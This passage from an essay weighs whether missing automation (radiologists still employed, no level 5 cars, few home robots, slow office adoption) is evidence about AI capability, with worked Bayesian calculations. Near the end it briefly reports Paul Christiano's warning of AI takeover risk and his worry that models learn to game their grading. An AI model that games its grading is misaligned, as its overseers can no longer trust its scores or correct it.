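Specialized models have also become broader. Nearly everything on the market in 2020 was limited to one finding on one kind of scan, but the best systems no longer are. *A frontier machine intelligence for human neuroimaging* describes Neuro-VL, which Hollon and colleagues (2026) trained on nearly a million brain and nerve imaging studies from routine care. It reads a whole examination, compares it with earlier ones and writes a report, and it did better than leading general models. The *Harrison.Rad 1.5 Technical Report* (2026) describes a model that drafts X-ray reports from the images, earlier scans and the patient's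 clinical details.

### Approval, liability and payment

The FDA has one process for software that assists a doctor and a stricter one for software that works alone. A company selling an assistive product must show that the product performs as well as those already on the market. To sell an autonomous one, it must also show that the software will reject images it can't handle, such as blurred scans or those from an unusual machine. IDx-DR, one of the few approved autonomous products, checks photographs of the eye for damage caused by diabetes. It accepts only adults with no earlier diagnosis of that damage and only images above a set quality, and refers everyone else to an eye specialist. A company that retrains its model may need new approval, so products on the market tend to lag behind the best models.

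Malpractice insurers are a separate obstacle. Diagnostic errors account for about a third of American malpractice payouts, and a fault in one program could harm patients in hundreds of hospitals at once. Standard contracts now often cover only readings that a licensed doctor has reviewed, and one insurer has a clause called the "Absolute AI Exclusion." The maker of IDx-DR got around this by promising to pay for damage from the software's errors when clinics use it as approved.

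Euronews (2024) reported that radiologists would probably keep double-checking AI for fear of being held responsible, which would wipe out much of the time saved. The radiologist Saurabh Jha compared such software to a passenger who keeps pointing out everything on the road.

American insurers pay a doctor for interpreting a scan, so a hospital that let software sign the report could lose that fee unless the insurer agreed to a new one. Even a small fee can affect adoption. A payment of $7 a scan helped spread the mammogram software, although the software didn't help patients.

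Many of these rules respond to real weaknesses in the software. An insurer that excludes autonomous readings might be protecting itself from the confident errors that the Ashoka group measured. If the evidence improved, the rules would probably loosen some years later, unlike New York's contract for subway conductors.

### Why faster reading has not meant fewer radiologists

In the early 2000s hospitals replaced film with digital images. At Vancouver General Hospital, radiologists' productivity rose 27 percent for ordinary X-rays and 98 percent for CT within a year. In one set of figures, the wait for reports on discharged emergency patients fell from 76 hours to 38. Doctors responded by ordering more scans. The number of scans per 1,000 insured Americans rose 60 percent between 2000 and 2008, and no radiologists lost their jobs because of the change.

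Suppose software took over all the reading and radiologists' other work took as long per scan as before. Each scan would then need 64 percent of the radiologist time it needs now, and hospitals would need all their current radiologists if the number of scans rose by

1 ÷ 0.64 − 1 ≈ 56 percent

That is slightly less than the increase after digitization. Demand might not grow as much a second time. The ACR expects growth of only 17 to 25 percent by 2055 for the main types of scan, though its projection does not assume that AI makes reading much cheaper. But the calculation shows that the number of radiologists could stay stable even if reading were fully automated, just as the number of telephone operators kept growing after callers began to dial for themselves.

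Because of demand, the profession would not shrink much even if radiologists stopped reading each scan, so the number of radiologists is a poor measure of what the software can do. Demand does not explain why a radiologist still reads each scan.

### Places that use fewer doctors

European breast screening programs usually have two radiologists read each mammogram, so a program can drop one and still have a doctor responsible. In a Swedish trial with more than 100,000 women, software scored each mammogram for risk. One radiologist read the low-risk images and two read the others, with the software's marks to help them. This cut the reading work by about 44 percent, and the radiologists found more cancers than in ordinary double reading. Results published in 2026 on cancers that appeared between screenings were no worse with the software.

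The trial is much stronger evidence than a benchmark, because it followed real patients in ordinary screening. But it tested a narrower claim than Hinton's, since a radiologist still looked at every image.

European regulators have gone further with chest X-rays. In 2022 the Lithuanian company Oxipit obtained certification for software that reports on a chest X-ray by itself if it finds nothing abnormal and passes all others to a radiologist. The Ashoka test rewards the same division of labor, but Oxipit's software works alone only on scans that are clearly normal.

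Outside radiology, Utah is testing a gradual way to give AI permission to prescribe. On October 5, 2026, it began a pilot in which an AI system from Nolla Health can prescribe acne treatments to new patients without a doctor's visit, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (2026). The system can choose only from a short list of creams and other skin treatments. A doctor approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews prescriptions afterward for the next 400, and then checks a weekly sample.

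By the rule of three, 100 patients without a serious error would show with 95 percent confidence that the error rate is below 3 percent, and 500 would lower that limit to 0.6 percent. That seems adequate for a low-risk product such as acne cream, but screening mammograms need far more cases because only about six women in 1,000 have a cancer that the scan can find. The first 500 scans would include about three cancers, too few to estimate well how often the software misses one. To show that it misses fewer than 10 percent, a hospital would need 30 cancers in a row without a miss, or about 5,000 scans. A busy screening program could collect that many in months, and it is far fewer than the 30 million flights needed for airliners with one pilot.

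### What the radiologists showed in 2020 and what they show now

Someone who doubted Hinton in 2020 because American hospitals still employed radiologists was right, but on weak evidence. Hospitals would have had radiologists reading scans whether or not software could do it, because the FDA had approved almost nothing to work alone and insurers wouldn't cover it. The radiologists' presence therefore had a likelihood ratio of about 1, meaning it was almost no evidence either way. The accuracy studies, however, were good evidence that the software wasn't ready. Suppose studies would find a large drop in accuracy at a new hospital 60 percent of the time if software was worse than radiologists, and only 5 percent of the time if it was at least as good. The likelihood ratio is then 12, which raises a 50 percent belief that the software wasn't ready to 92 percent.

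The ten years Hinton allowed in 2016 for software to become better than radiologists at reading scans have passed. Software now does better than radiologists on some single findings and is nearly as accurate on difficult cases, but it is worse at recognizing when it might be wrong. So he was wrong about five years and, for reading scans in general, wrong about ten, though by much less than the number of working radiologists suggests.

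Gans draws a different conclusion from radiology's survival. He treats radiologists as the canary in the coal mine, and because they still have jobs, he is more confident that AI will not displace workers. Their survival is reassuring only if capable software would have displaced them. Given the approval rules, insurance and growing demand for scans, radiologists would very probably still have their jobs even if software had matched them two years ago. If that probability is 95 percent, someone who was 50 percent confident that software can't match radiologists at reading scans should be only 51 percent confident after seeing them keep their jobs. Their survival is somewhat better evidence about displacement in other jobs with the same protections, which is closer to what Gans was arguing.

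Sceptics who cite the number of working radiologists as proof that general AI is weak are therefore relying on a figure that hardly changes as the technology improves. Between September and November 2025 the best general model's score on the same 50 cases rose by at least 21 percentage points, and the next spring American programs offered more training places than ever. The confident wrong answers are better evidence for the sceptics' view, because they are a limit of the software. The productivity figures are also mixed so far. In May 2026 Issue Number One's *AI promised productivity gains for radiologists* (2026) reported that checking and validating the tools took up much of the time they were supposed to save. That December the radiologist Nina Kottler described robust efficiency gains from generative AI in an interview covered by Hall (2026) in *Diagnostic Imaging's Weekly Scan*.

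## Forecasts of general AI drawn from missing drivers and robots

People who expect general AI to take decades often point to driving and housework as well as radiology. They argue that automating almost everything people can do is far off because we have not yet automated things a teenager or a ten-year-old can manage.

### Driving as a lower bound

The roboticist Rodney Brooks set out the argument in *AGI Has Been Delayed* in May 2019. He reasoned that a machine with all of a person's abilities could drive a car, so general AI (also called artificial general intelligence, or AGI) cannot arrive before cars that drive as people do. Brooks took his date for those cars from Chris Urmson, who had said they would join the roads "over the next 30 to 50 years," which is between 2049 and 2069 counting from 2019.

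Brooks expected general AI much later than that. Martin Ford surveyed eighteen people for a book, and their average date for human-level AI was 2099. Brooks, who was one of them, had answered 2200 and thought the average wildly optimistic. Urmson's range doesn't support this view, since it ends 30 years before 2099. The rest of the delay comes from Brooks's opinion that general intelligence is far harder than driving.

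Answering readers, Brooks put the logic in terms of sets. General AI includes driving and much else, so

date of general AI ≥ date of driverless cars

If general AI includes driving, this is true by definition. The weak point is the date Brooks used for the cars.

Urmson seems to have been describing how long driverless cars would take to spread. One reader quoted another interview from 2019 in which Urmson expected small deployments within five years, followed by a phase-in over 30 to 50 years. Brooks replied that Urmson meant level 5 cars, which can drive on any road at any time without human help. Urmson may also have thought level 5 cars would take that long, but both quotes are about adoption. Waymo opened its driverless taxi service 17 months after the essay and now gives more than half a million rides a week.

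Brooks was right about the near future, and Waymo's cars still fall short of level 5. When Elon Musk promised a million self-driving Teslas by 2020, Brooks predicted that Tesla would have no driverless taxis at the end of 2020, and it had none. Brooks also dismissed Urmson's suggestion that tens of thousands of driverless vehicles might be on the road by 2021. Even in November 2026, Waymo's whole fleet was 4,488 cars.

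A deeper problem is that general AI would itself be one way to get a driverless car. If someone built it in 2035, it could drive in 2035, even if every car company had failed by then. So

date of driverless cars = the earlier of (date car engineers succeed, date of general AI)

Urmson was presumably forecasting what car engineers would achieve, without asking whether general AI might come first. Suppose the engineers have a 50 percent chance of success by 2049, and someone independently gives general AI a 40 percent chance by then. The chance of driverless cars by 2049 is then

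1 − 0.5 × 0.6 = 70 percent

and the 40 percent doesn't have to change. Using the engineers' date as a limit on general AI assumes that general AI won't come first, which is what Brooks was trying to show. The lack of a level 5 car does prove that general AI has not arrived yet.

### LeCun's teenager and house cat

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks and formerly Meta's leading AI scientist, has often made a similar comparison. At a summit in India on February 19, 2026, he granted that AI could pass the bar exam and excel in mathematics olympiads, but said that no car could teach itself to drive in 20 hours of practice, as a 17-year-old does (Gairola 2026, *Yann LeCun Says LLMs Are 'Incredibly' Useful*). He used the same example in a lecture described in Columbia Engineering's *Meta's Yann LeCun Asks How AIs Will Match and Exceed Human-Level Intelligence*.

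At Davos on January 22, 2026, Yann LeCun focused on robots. Stellar Moments' *Yann LeCun* (2026) summarized his view that the industry's work on language models would never produce a robot that can clear a dinner table. In a post on X, he wrote that there were no level 5 cars, no domestic robots that could do what a ten-year-old can do on the first attempt, and no robots "nearly as smart as a house cat."

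LeCun's complaint is mainly about how machines learn, so Waymo's success doesn't refute it. A person who practices driving for 20 hours at 30 miles an hour covers 600 miles. Waymo had driven about 20 million miles on public roads by early 2020, about 33,000 times as many.

The comparison with a 17-year-old who learns to drive in 20 hours is unfair to the car, because the teenager has already spent about 100,000 waking hours looking at the world. Before the first lesson, the teenager knows what a pedestrian is and that a child may be following a rolling ball. The 20 hours are only the time it takes to add driving to that knowledge. LeCun would probably agree, since he thinks machines lack this kind of background knowledge and wants to build systems that learn it. He has left Meta to start a company based on that idea, so he has a stake in whether it is right.

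Slow learning also matters more for some jobs than others. A system that needs 33,000 times as much practice as a person is at a serious disadvantage if each hour of practice wears out a robot, but much less so if it can practice quickly in a data center on text, code or mathematics.

### Three missed forecasts

In October 2025 a sceptic put the chance of general AI by 2032 below 0.1 percent and cited three forecasts that had failed. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had said in March 2025 that AI would write 90 percent of code within about six months. Hinton had expected software to overtake radiologists within five years, and car executives had promised driverless cars that never came. The sceptic argued that if AI was late at coding, reading scans and driving, people should doubt that it will soon do much more than all three.

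The failure of earlier bold forecasts is a good reason to distrust the dates enthusiasts give, but a weak reason to put the probability of general AI by 2032 as low as 0.1 percent. Suppose bold forecasts fail 90 percent of the time when general AI is near, and always fail when it is far off. Each failure then has a likelihood ratio of 1 ÷ 0.9, or 1.11, in favor of general AI being far off, and three independent failures have a ratio of 1.37. Someone who started at 10 percent would drop to about 7.5 percent. Dropping to 0.1 percent would take a ratio of about 111.

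The sceptic had other reasons, including doubts about how much further language models could improve. Two of them were that language models had made no new scientific discovery and that they were terrible at agentic tasks, meaning multi-step jobs that a model carries out on a computer by itself. Both stopped being true in less than a year.

### Moravec's paradox

In the 1980s, the roboticist Hans Moravec pointed out that machines often reason better than they see and move, and he explained this by evolution. Animals have been improving at seeing, balancing and grasping for hundreds of millions of years, so people do these things without noticing the effort. Abstract reasoning is recent, and people are bad enough at it to notice how hard it is.

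The argument that harder automation is far off because easier automation has not happened works only if tasks sit on one scale of difficulty, but Moravec's paradox is a reason to think there are at least two.

| Task | Perception and movement needed | Reasoning needed |
|---|---|---|
| Driving in a city | 8 | 3 |
| Proving new theorems | 0 | 9 |
| Everything people can do | 8 | 9 |

A machine that scores 5 for perception and movement and 9 for reasoning can prove theorems but can't drive. If a person is driving, we can conclude that machines lack enough of at least one of these abilities to drive, but not that their reasoning is below 9. People call driving easier than proving theorems because almost everyone perceives and moves well enough to drive, while very few people reason well enough to prove theorems.

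Brooks's inequality still holds, because it concerns the tasks in the bottom row, which need both abilities. The argument fails when someone uses the lack of an AI driver to forecast AI's progress on theorems, contracts or scientific research.

The two kinds of task also differ in how much training data is available. The internet supplied language models with an enormous amount of human writing, but there is no comparable store of human movement. The robot company Figure is trying to build one. Wallstreetcn's *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务”*, a Chinese-language report from September 2026, says that Figure's dataset grows by about 35 minutes of recorded human activity every second, equivalent to filming 2,100 people around the clock.

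### Mathematics in 2026

In December 2024, more than 1,000 AI researchers estimated when AI would solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as one of the Millennium Prize Problems. Their median answer was about 2054 (Todd 2026, *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*).

On September 8, 2026, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, about 28 years ahead of that estimate. The proof, which a computer has checked, shows that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. About 10,000 AI agents found it in 88 hours, Live Science reported in *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026). In November the mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, relying heavily on AI, proved that the same thing can happen with no outside force. The same month, a proof made with AI appeared for the Riemann hypothesis,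 an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers.

Hardly anyone had expected this. Todd names Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, as an exception, in July 2025. Gary Marcus, who had expected other kinds of AI to run into the same troubles as driverless cars, called Schmidt's forecast "pure fantasy."

When the proofs appeared, Waymo was serving parts of 13 areas and had just taken its cars off the freeways. Someone who ranked the tasks by how hard they are for people would have expected a car that could drive anywhere long before a proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

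### How other AI forecasts did

Benjamin Todd, a writer who argued in early 2025 that general AI by 2030 was a serious possibility, scored 18 months of forecasts in October 2026, including his own.

| Measure | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics problems | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
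| Length of task that AI completes 80 percent of the time, as measured by the evaluation group METR | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| Combined yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, at the current rate | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Todd's forecasts for both tests were more optimistic than most of the panel's but still far too low. Superforecasters, who have the best records of predicting world events, underestimated progress most, along with the general public. AI researchers did better, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd estimated that what those leaders promised in six months usually took six to 18. If so, Amodei's missed date for coding was weak evidence that the advance he predicted was far away.

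Todd chose the forecasts he scored, and another survey found forecasters more accurate than he did. In Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, the median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40 percent, and the result was 40.7 percent. The median was about right on RE-Bench, a test of AI research skills, and 20 points too low on Cybench, a test of hacking. Todd also says his own revenue forecast for 2026 might have been too optimistic, though still within the range he allowed for. He and most other forecasters correctly predicted that AI would not yet have large effects on economic growth or employment.

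Every test in the table measures work on a computer. AI progressed on these tests faster than almost anyone predicted, but this is no evidence about whether robots are also improving faster than predicted.

### Household robots

*Humanoid Robot Hype Meets an 88% Household Task Fail Rate* (Ticong, April 2026) reported a finding from Stanford's AI Index that robots failed about 88 percent of household tasks. By September the robotics company Figure had done much better on a narrower test. It rented 30 homes its robots had never entered and had them tidy a living room, make a bed and fold towels. The robots completed 56 percent of the trials, according to *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* (Salvador, 2026). A version of their model trained without recordings of human activity completed 9 percent.

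The scoring was strict. A robot had to put away all 13 to 15 toys, and a trial failed if a person stepped in for safety even once. But the robots had practiced the three chores elsewhere, as Wallstreetcn explained, so the test measured whether they could do familiar chores in strange homes and not whether they could take on a new one. If each chore succeeds 56 percent of the time and the failures are independent, a household that asked for all three would get them all

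0.56³ ≈ 18 percent

of the time, or less than one day in five.

Rivière and Denain (2026) reviewed the evidence on robots task by task in *Where Autonomy Works*, a report for the research group Epoch AI. Robots already deliver food and carry goods through warehouses. In warehouses designed around them, they also pick thousands of kinds of item from shelves with over 99 percent reliability. Laundry folding and tidying are the household chores closest to real use. Nobody has shown a robot cooking a whole recipe, and the best demonstration of furniture assembly used one type of plank while a person did all the screwing. Rivière and Denain think the main obstacle is getting robots to cope with rooms and objects they haven't trained on. Robots are also usually three to ten times slower than people, but Rivière and Denain consider this less important because a robot can work while its owner is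 out.

Companies are already selling humanoid robots. *Humanoid home robots are on the market* (Sandoval, 2026) reports that 1X's home robot, Neo, costs $20,000, but that for difficult chores a 1X employee in a virtual reality headset takes control and can see inside the home. An executive quoted in University of Georgia's *Robots pour cocktails and run marathons, but still can't multitask* said that most humanoids on show are remotely controlled or limited to specific paths and chores. The research firm Counterpoint counted more than 38,000 humanoids shipped in the first nine months of 2026, according to the industry site HumanoidMegaHub, but most of the recent growth came from theme parks, shops and public venues.

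The lack of home robots is much better evidence about the state of technology than the continued use of train drivers. No union contract or federal rule reserves folding laundry for people, and there is plenty of demand. People already spend about $10 billion a year on robots that only vacuum or mow, and Rivière and Denain think a $20,000 machine that did laundry and cleaning with over 90 percent reliability would open a large market. Suppose that if such a machine had existed for three years, there would be a 10 percent chance of home robots still being as rare as they are now. Their rarity is then 10 times as likely if no such machine has existed for that long, which raises a 50 percent belief that none has to 91 percent.

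LeCun has been right about the dinner table so far, but how long that will last is much less clear. Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip company Nvidia, said in March 2025 that useful humanoids were a few years away. That September, according to Scientific American's *Why Humanoid Robots Still Can't Survive in the Real World*, Brooks said the first profitable humanoids with even minimal dexterity were more than ten years away. In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, he argued that the billions being spent on training them would not make them dexterous.

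Although Wang Xingxing has an interest in optimism as head of the Chinese robot maker Unitree, he thought in August 2026 that robots might be years from their "ChatGPT moment," according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) in *CEO of viral backflipping robot company says robots may be years from*. By October he expected it within one or two years, according to the title of China Daily's *Unitree chief says humanoid AI's 'ChatGPT moment' arriving in 1-2 yrs* (2026).

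### Why mathematics may be a special case

Sceptics can fairly reply to the mathematics results that general AI still doesn't exist, and that mathematics and code suit machines unusually well because a computer can check the answers.

To see how much this helps, suppose an AI finds a correct proof once in 1,000 attempts. If a program can recognize the correct one, 5,000 attempts give a

1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 99 percent

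chance of success, and nobody has to look at the failures. A car that handled one left turn in 1,000 correctly would be useless, because it can't take back the other 999. Even a car that handled 999 out of 1,000 would be far too dangerous.

Much intellectual work is harder to check and retry than a mathematical proof, but easier than a left turn in traffic. A programmer can run tests, though they may miss something. Nobody can run a merger 5,000 times and keep the best result, and a legal strategy may not prove wrong for years. In radiology, where the models gave confident wrong answers on difficult scans, checking an answer takes a specialist.

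Some forecasters expect progress to continue but still think broad ability is a long way off. In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts and superforecasters when AI would beat 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming this happens this century, the median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster 2047, according to *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026).

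The milestone leaves out physical jobs, so Brooks's inequality doesn't apply to it, and an AI could reach it without being able to drive. It is still very demanding because AI must meet it in every occupation it covers, so the date depends on the one that takes longest. The panel answered before the Navier–Stokes proof, and Todd found that superforecasters' predictions lagged events more than those of the other groups. Both are reasons to suspect that 2047 is too late, though doing well on tests and raising revenue are much narrower achievements than beating good professionals at everything.

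### Christiano's lost bets

Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, has lost money by being too optimistic about driverless cars. In early 2016 he bet at even odds that people in ten American cities would be able to hail one by July 2023, and he later made about a dozen similar bets because almost everyone he spoke to disagreed. In April 2016 he put the probability at 60 percent. Only Phoenix clearly qualified by the deadline.

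Christiano decided that he should have said 30 to 40 percent, and that 10 percent would have been about as unreasonable as 60. The loss led him to give more weight to sceptical starting assumptions, and to think the gap between a system that is pretty good and one that is good enough to use is wider than test scores suggest. He stressed that this was a small update.

Bayes' rule gives a similar answer. Suppose the ten cities had a 60 percent chance under an optimistic outlook and a 30 percent chance under a sceptical one. A miss then had a 40 percent chance under the optimistic outlook and a 70 percent chance under the sceptical one, so it favors the sceptical outlook by 70 ÷ 40, or 1.75. That raises 50 percent confidence in the sceptical outlook to 64 percent. Losing a dozen bets doesn't make the evidence a dozen times stronger, because they were all about more or less the same event.

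Christiano did not conclude that general AI must be far off. He thought driving might well be as hard for machines as engineering or science, since people evolved to perceive and react quickly. He also doubted that reliability would be as big a problem elsewhere, because most jobs don't consist of long sequences of snap decisions that nobody can check. In 2023 he gave a 30 percent chance that by July 2033 AI would have the economic impact of cheap simulations of any human expert. The AI researchers he most respected thought that was too low, whereas the people he knew in the car industry had thought 30 percent was too high for self-driving cars.

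He also made a new forecast for cars. His median estimate was that they would be in service in ten of the 50 largest American cities in about two and a half years, or roughly the start of 2026. Waymo had 13 operating areas by November 2026, so that forecast was about right or slightly early.

His view of AI has since become much more urgent. In November 2026 he told an audience in Toronto that there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years," according to Forbes Australia's *'Sock puppets'* (2026). He worries that training rewards models for high scores rather than for helping people, and that they are learning to game the grading. His experience with cars did not make him a sceptic about AI in general, though one expert's alarm doesn't prove that an AI capable of a takeover is near.

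### What has failed and what is untested

The lack of driverless cars and capable robots did not mean that achievements in reasoning were far off, so that part of the argument has failed. Anyone who said in 2019 that AI was decades from solving a Millennium problem because it couldn't drive across a city was wrong by decades. Sceptics can't explain the error by saying that driverless cars arrived early, because a car that can drive itself anywhere still doesn't exist.

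It is too early to judge the claim that AI able to do everything people do, including physical work, will come long after level 5 cars. The claim could prove correct, but the last abilities could also arrive close together, especially if AI systems that are good at research speed up work on robots.

The mathematics results leave open a narrower claim, that rare situations and serious mistakes will slow AI in law, medicine and management as they slowed it in driving. Theorems are a poor test of this because a failed proof does almost no harm. Jobs in which mistakes are serious and hard to notice would be a much better test.

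## Office work and language models

Writing emails, checking invoices and summarizing documents takes no physical skill, and companies can rent a language model to do any of it for a few cents. Yet companies still pay people for this work. People who make the newest form of the argument from missing automation see this as a sign that the models are much less able than their test scores suggest.

Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on a podcast, made this argument in two essays in 2025. In June, Patel (2025) rejected the idea that stodgy managers were keeping large companies from rebuilding their work around language models. He had spent more than a hundred hours trying to get the models to tidy his podcast transcripts, pick out clips to post online and help write essays. He rated them five out of ten at these short, text-in, text-out tasks.

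Patel's main complaint was that the models lacked what he calls continual learning, the ability to improve with practice. A human editor learns over months what the host and the audience like. A model can pick up some of this during a session, but it loses nearly all of it when the session ends. He compared this to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away at the first mistake and giving the next student written notes on what went wrong. Two Anthropic researchers had told him that AI would automate white-collar work within five years even if the technology stopped improving. Patel thought that if progress stopped, less than 25 percent of white-collar employment would disappear.

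That December, Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, called slow adoption a "cope", meaning a comforting excuse for models that couldn't do the work. His argument runs like this:

1. A company could put a human-level AI to work more easily than it can hire a person.
2. Companies hire people all the time, and knowledge workers together earn tens of trillions of dollars a year.
3. If the models were at human level, companies would already be spending trillions of dollars on them.
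4. Companies spend a tiny fraction of that.
5. So the models are not at human level.

### Why Patel compares software with a new employee

The comparison with hiring is meant to show that the usual delay in adopting new technology would not apply. AT&T took decades to replace its operators partly because it also had to change its billing, buildings and telephone numbers. A company that hires an accountant changes almost nothing, since it already has the desk, the software and the supervisor. An AI that could do everything an accountant does would fit in the same way.

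Patel quotes the researcher Steven Byrnes, who points out that skilled, enterprising immigrants fit into an economy quickly without anyone redesigning it for them. Software would have further advantages because it could read a company's messages and files in minutes, and because every copy of a tested model is the same, whereas employers struggle to tell good applicants from bad ones. In terms of Bayes' rule, Patel is arguing that a feasible AI worker would almost never go unused, so the likelihood ratio is very large.

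Even a highly skilled surgeon who trained abroad usually has to repeat years of training before practicing in the United States. Liability and licensing would also slow a capable AI in medicine and law, but they don't explain why podcast producers still pay human editors.

More seriously, the comparison works only for an AI that can do the whole job. If software can do 60 percent of an accountant's tasks, the company has to split the job, decide who checks the software and change how work moves between people and the software. This kind of reorganization held up AT&T. Patel's argument is therefore strong evidence that nobody is selling a complete substitute for an office worker, but it doesn't show that the models are bad at the separate tasks.

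Patel's figures also overstate the gap. He put AI companies' revenue four orders of magnitude below wages. If knowledge workers earn $30 trillion, that would be $3 billion. OpenAI and Anthropic alone were earning $100 billion a year by July 2026, by Todd's count. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, put growth in the leading companies' revenue at 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and an annual rate of eightfold in 2026 so far. Working back from July at eightfold a year gives

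$100 billion ÷ √8 ≈ $35 billion

at the start of 2026, which is about 860 times less than the wages, or three orders of magnitude. By July the gap was 300-fold. It may not keep closing at that speed. Fortune (December 2026), in *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating*, put OpenAI's annualized revenue at about $50 billion, roughly unchanged in two months.

Revenue is also a poor measure of how much work the models do, because competition pushes the price toward the cost of running a model and away from the wage it replaces. If AI did a tenth of all knowledge work and charged 1 percent of the wage, it would earn

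$30 trillion × 0.1 × 0.01 = $30 billion

which is close to what the companies earned when Patel wrote. Nobody thinks AI was doing a tenth of the work then, and economic statistics would probably have shown it. But the revenue alone could not rule it out.

### Narayanan and Kapoor's account

*AI as Normal Technology*, published in April 2025 by the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor, is the best-known case for slow adoption. They predicted that AI would transform the economy over decades, and used "normal" to mean comparable to electricity or the internet.

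Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor divide the path from research to economic effect into four stages. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* explains them. For software that processes invoices, invention produces the language model, innovation turns it into a product that reads invoices, and adoption is a company's decision to use the product. Diffusion is the changes this requires around it, such as who approves payments, what the auditors accept and what the accounts staff do all day. Different things limit the speed of each stage. Narayanan told O'Reilly that adoption depends on how fast people change their behavior and organizations work out new business models, which follows a different logic from progress in the technology.

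Narayanan and Kapoor argued in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) that many of the limits on AI lie outside the AI systems, so an AI that improved its own design still could not remove them.

In 2025, Patel and his opponents both expected office work to change slowly. Patel attributed this to the models' inability to learn on the job, and expected companies to adopt them very quickly once they could. Narayanan and Kapoor attributed it to the time organizations take to change, and expected that delay to persist even with much better models. If they are right, the fact that people still do office work is no evidence about what the software can do.

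Someone who can't decide between the two accounts can average them. Suppose a capable AI office worker would have a 5 percent chance of going largely unused if Patel is right about adoption, and a 95 percent chance if Narayanan and Kapoor are. With equal weight on each account, the chance is 50 percent. Lack of use is certain if no such worker exists, so it is twice as likely in that case, and observing it raises a 50 percent belief that none exists to 67 percent.

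In *What will be left for us to work on?*, presented at a conference in Seoul, Narayanan (2026) defended the framework as correct unless there is a discontinuity, such as AI that improves itself. He added that nothing a company achieves in the lab will suddenly put everyone out of work.

### How many companies use AI

A quarter of American businesses use AI, according to a Census Bureau survey that Fortune reported in *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (December 2026). Among computing and publishing companies, the share is above 60 percent. Gallup surveyed employees and reported in *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (November 2026) that 53 percent used AI at work at least a few times a year in the third quarter, and 16 percent used it daily.

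The two surveys can both be right, because most businesses are small. A town might have 90 businesses of 5 people and 10 of 500. If all the large ones and 15 of the small ones use AI, then 25 percent of businesses use it, but those businesses employ 93 percent of the town's workers.

Neither figure counts cases in which software has replaced a person. Gallup's survey counts as users both a clerk who asks a chatbot to polish an email twice a year and someone who hands it most of the day's work. Adoption in the strict sense is therefore well below 53 percent.

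In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (August 2026), 37 percent of companies reported that AI had any effect on their operating profit, no more than before. This is weaker evidence for Patel than it appears, because profit can stay flat even when a tool works. Rivals who buy the same tool may cut their prices, so that the savings go to customers. A company may also be paying for the software and the staff at once, as happens in the middle of any reorganization.

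The 60 percent figure for computing and publishing companies is hard to interpret. Every company can buy the same models, so availability can't explain the gap between those industries and the rest. The gap might exist because their staff are comfortable with new software, as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect. It might also exist because the models are much better at code than at most other work.

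### Whether AI makes programmers faster

Experiments can measure whether the tools help, which surveys of use cannot. The evaluation group METR ran an experiment with experienced open-source programmers between February and June 2025. The programmers listed the tasks they planned to do, METR randomly allowed or forbade AI on each one, and the programmers recorded how long it took. Being allowed to use AI made them slower.

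METR began a larger trial that August, with 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks, and METR (2026) published the results in February.

| Trial | Programmers | Effect of AI on time per task | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | Original group | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| From August 2025 | 10 from the original group | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| From August 2025 | 47 new recruits | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

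The later results look unimpressive, and both intervals include no effect. But METR thinks they probably understate the speedup from AI, because many programmers no longer wanted to work without it. Some refused to take part. Between 30 and 50 percent of the programmers said they held back some tasks for fear that METR would forbid AI on them, and one avoided submitting tasks that took 2 hours with AI and 20 without.

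An experiment can greatly understate the time AI saves if programmers leave out the tasks it speeds up most. Suppose a programmer has seven tasks that take 2 hours each, or 1.8 with AI, and three that take 20 hours each, or 2 with AI. If the programmer submits only the seven, the measured saving is 10 percent. Across all ten tasks, AI cuts the time from 74 hours to 18.6, a saving of about 75 percent.

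The 75 percent may exaggerate the benefit, however, since a programmer without AI might not have done the three long tasks at all. Measured speedups can be large simply because people take on extra jobs that AI does quickly and that weren't worth doing before. In a survey that May, METR (2026) asked people separately about the value and the speed of their work with AI.

METR also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which may have driven some people away, and programmers who ran several AI agents at once found it hard to say how long anything took. Their own estimates can't settle how much the tools helped, since METR had found in its first trial that such estimates can be quite unreliable. In spring 2025, as with the mammogram software, wide use of a tool was poor evidence that it helped. A year later, METR could not easily find programmers willing to give up the tools, which was better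 evidence that they helped.

### When automating a task pays

Svanberg, Li and their colleagues found in their computer vision studies that automating most of the work would not be profitable for a company that had to bear the whole cost of a system. Automation with language models should be more profitable, because one model serves millions of customers, but plenty of office work is specific to one office.

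Patel gives an example from a dinner with a biologist and an AI researcher. The biologist said her recent work involved looking at slides and deciding whether a dot was a macrophage, a kind of immune cell, or only looked like one. The AI researcher replied that classifying images was a textbook problem and training a model for it would be easy.

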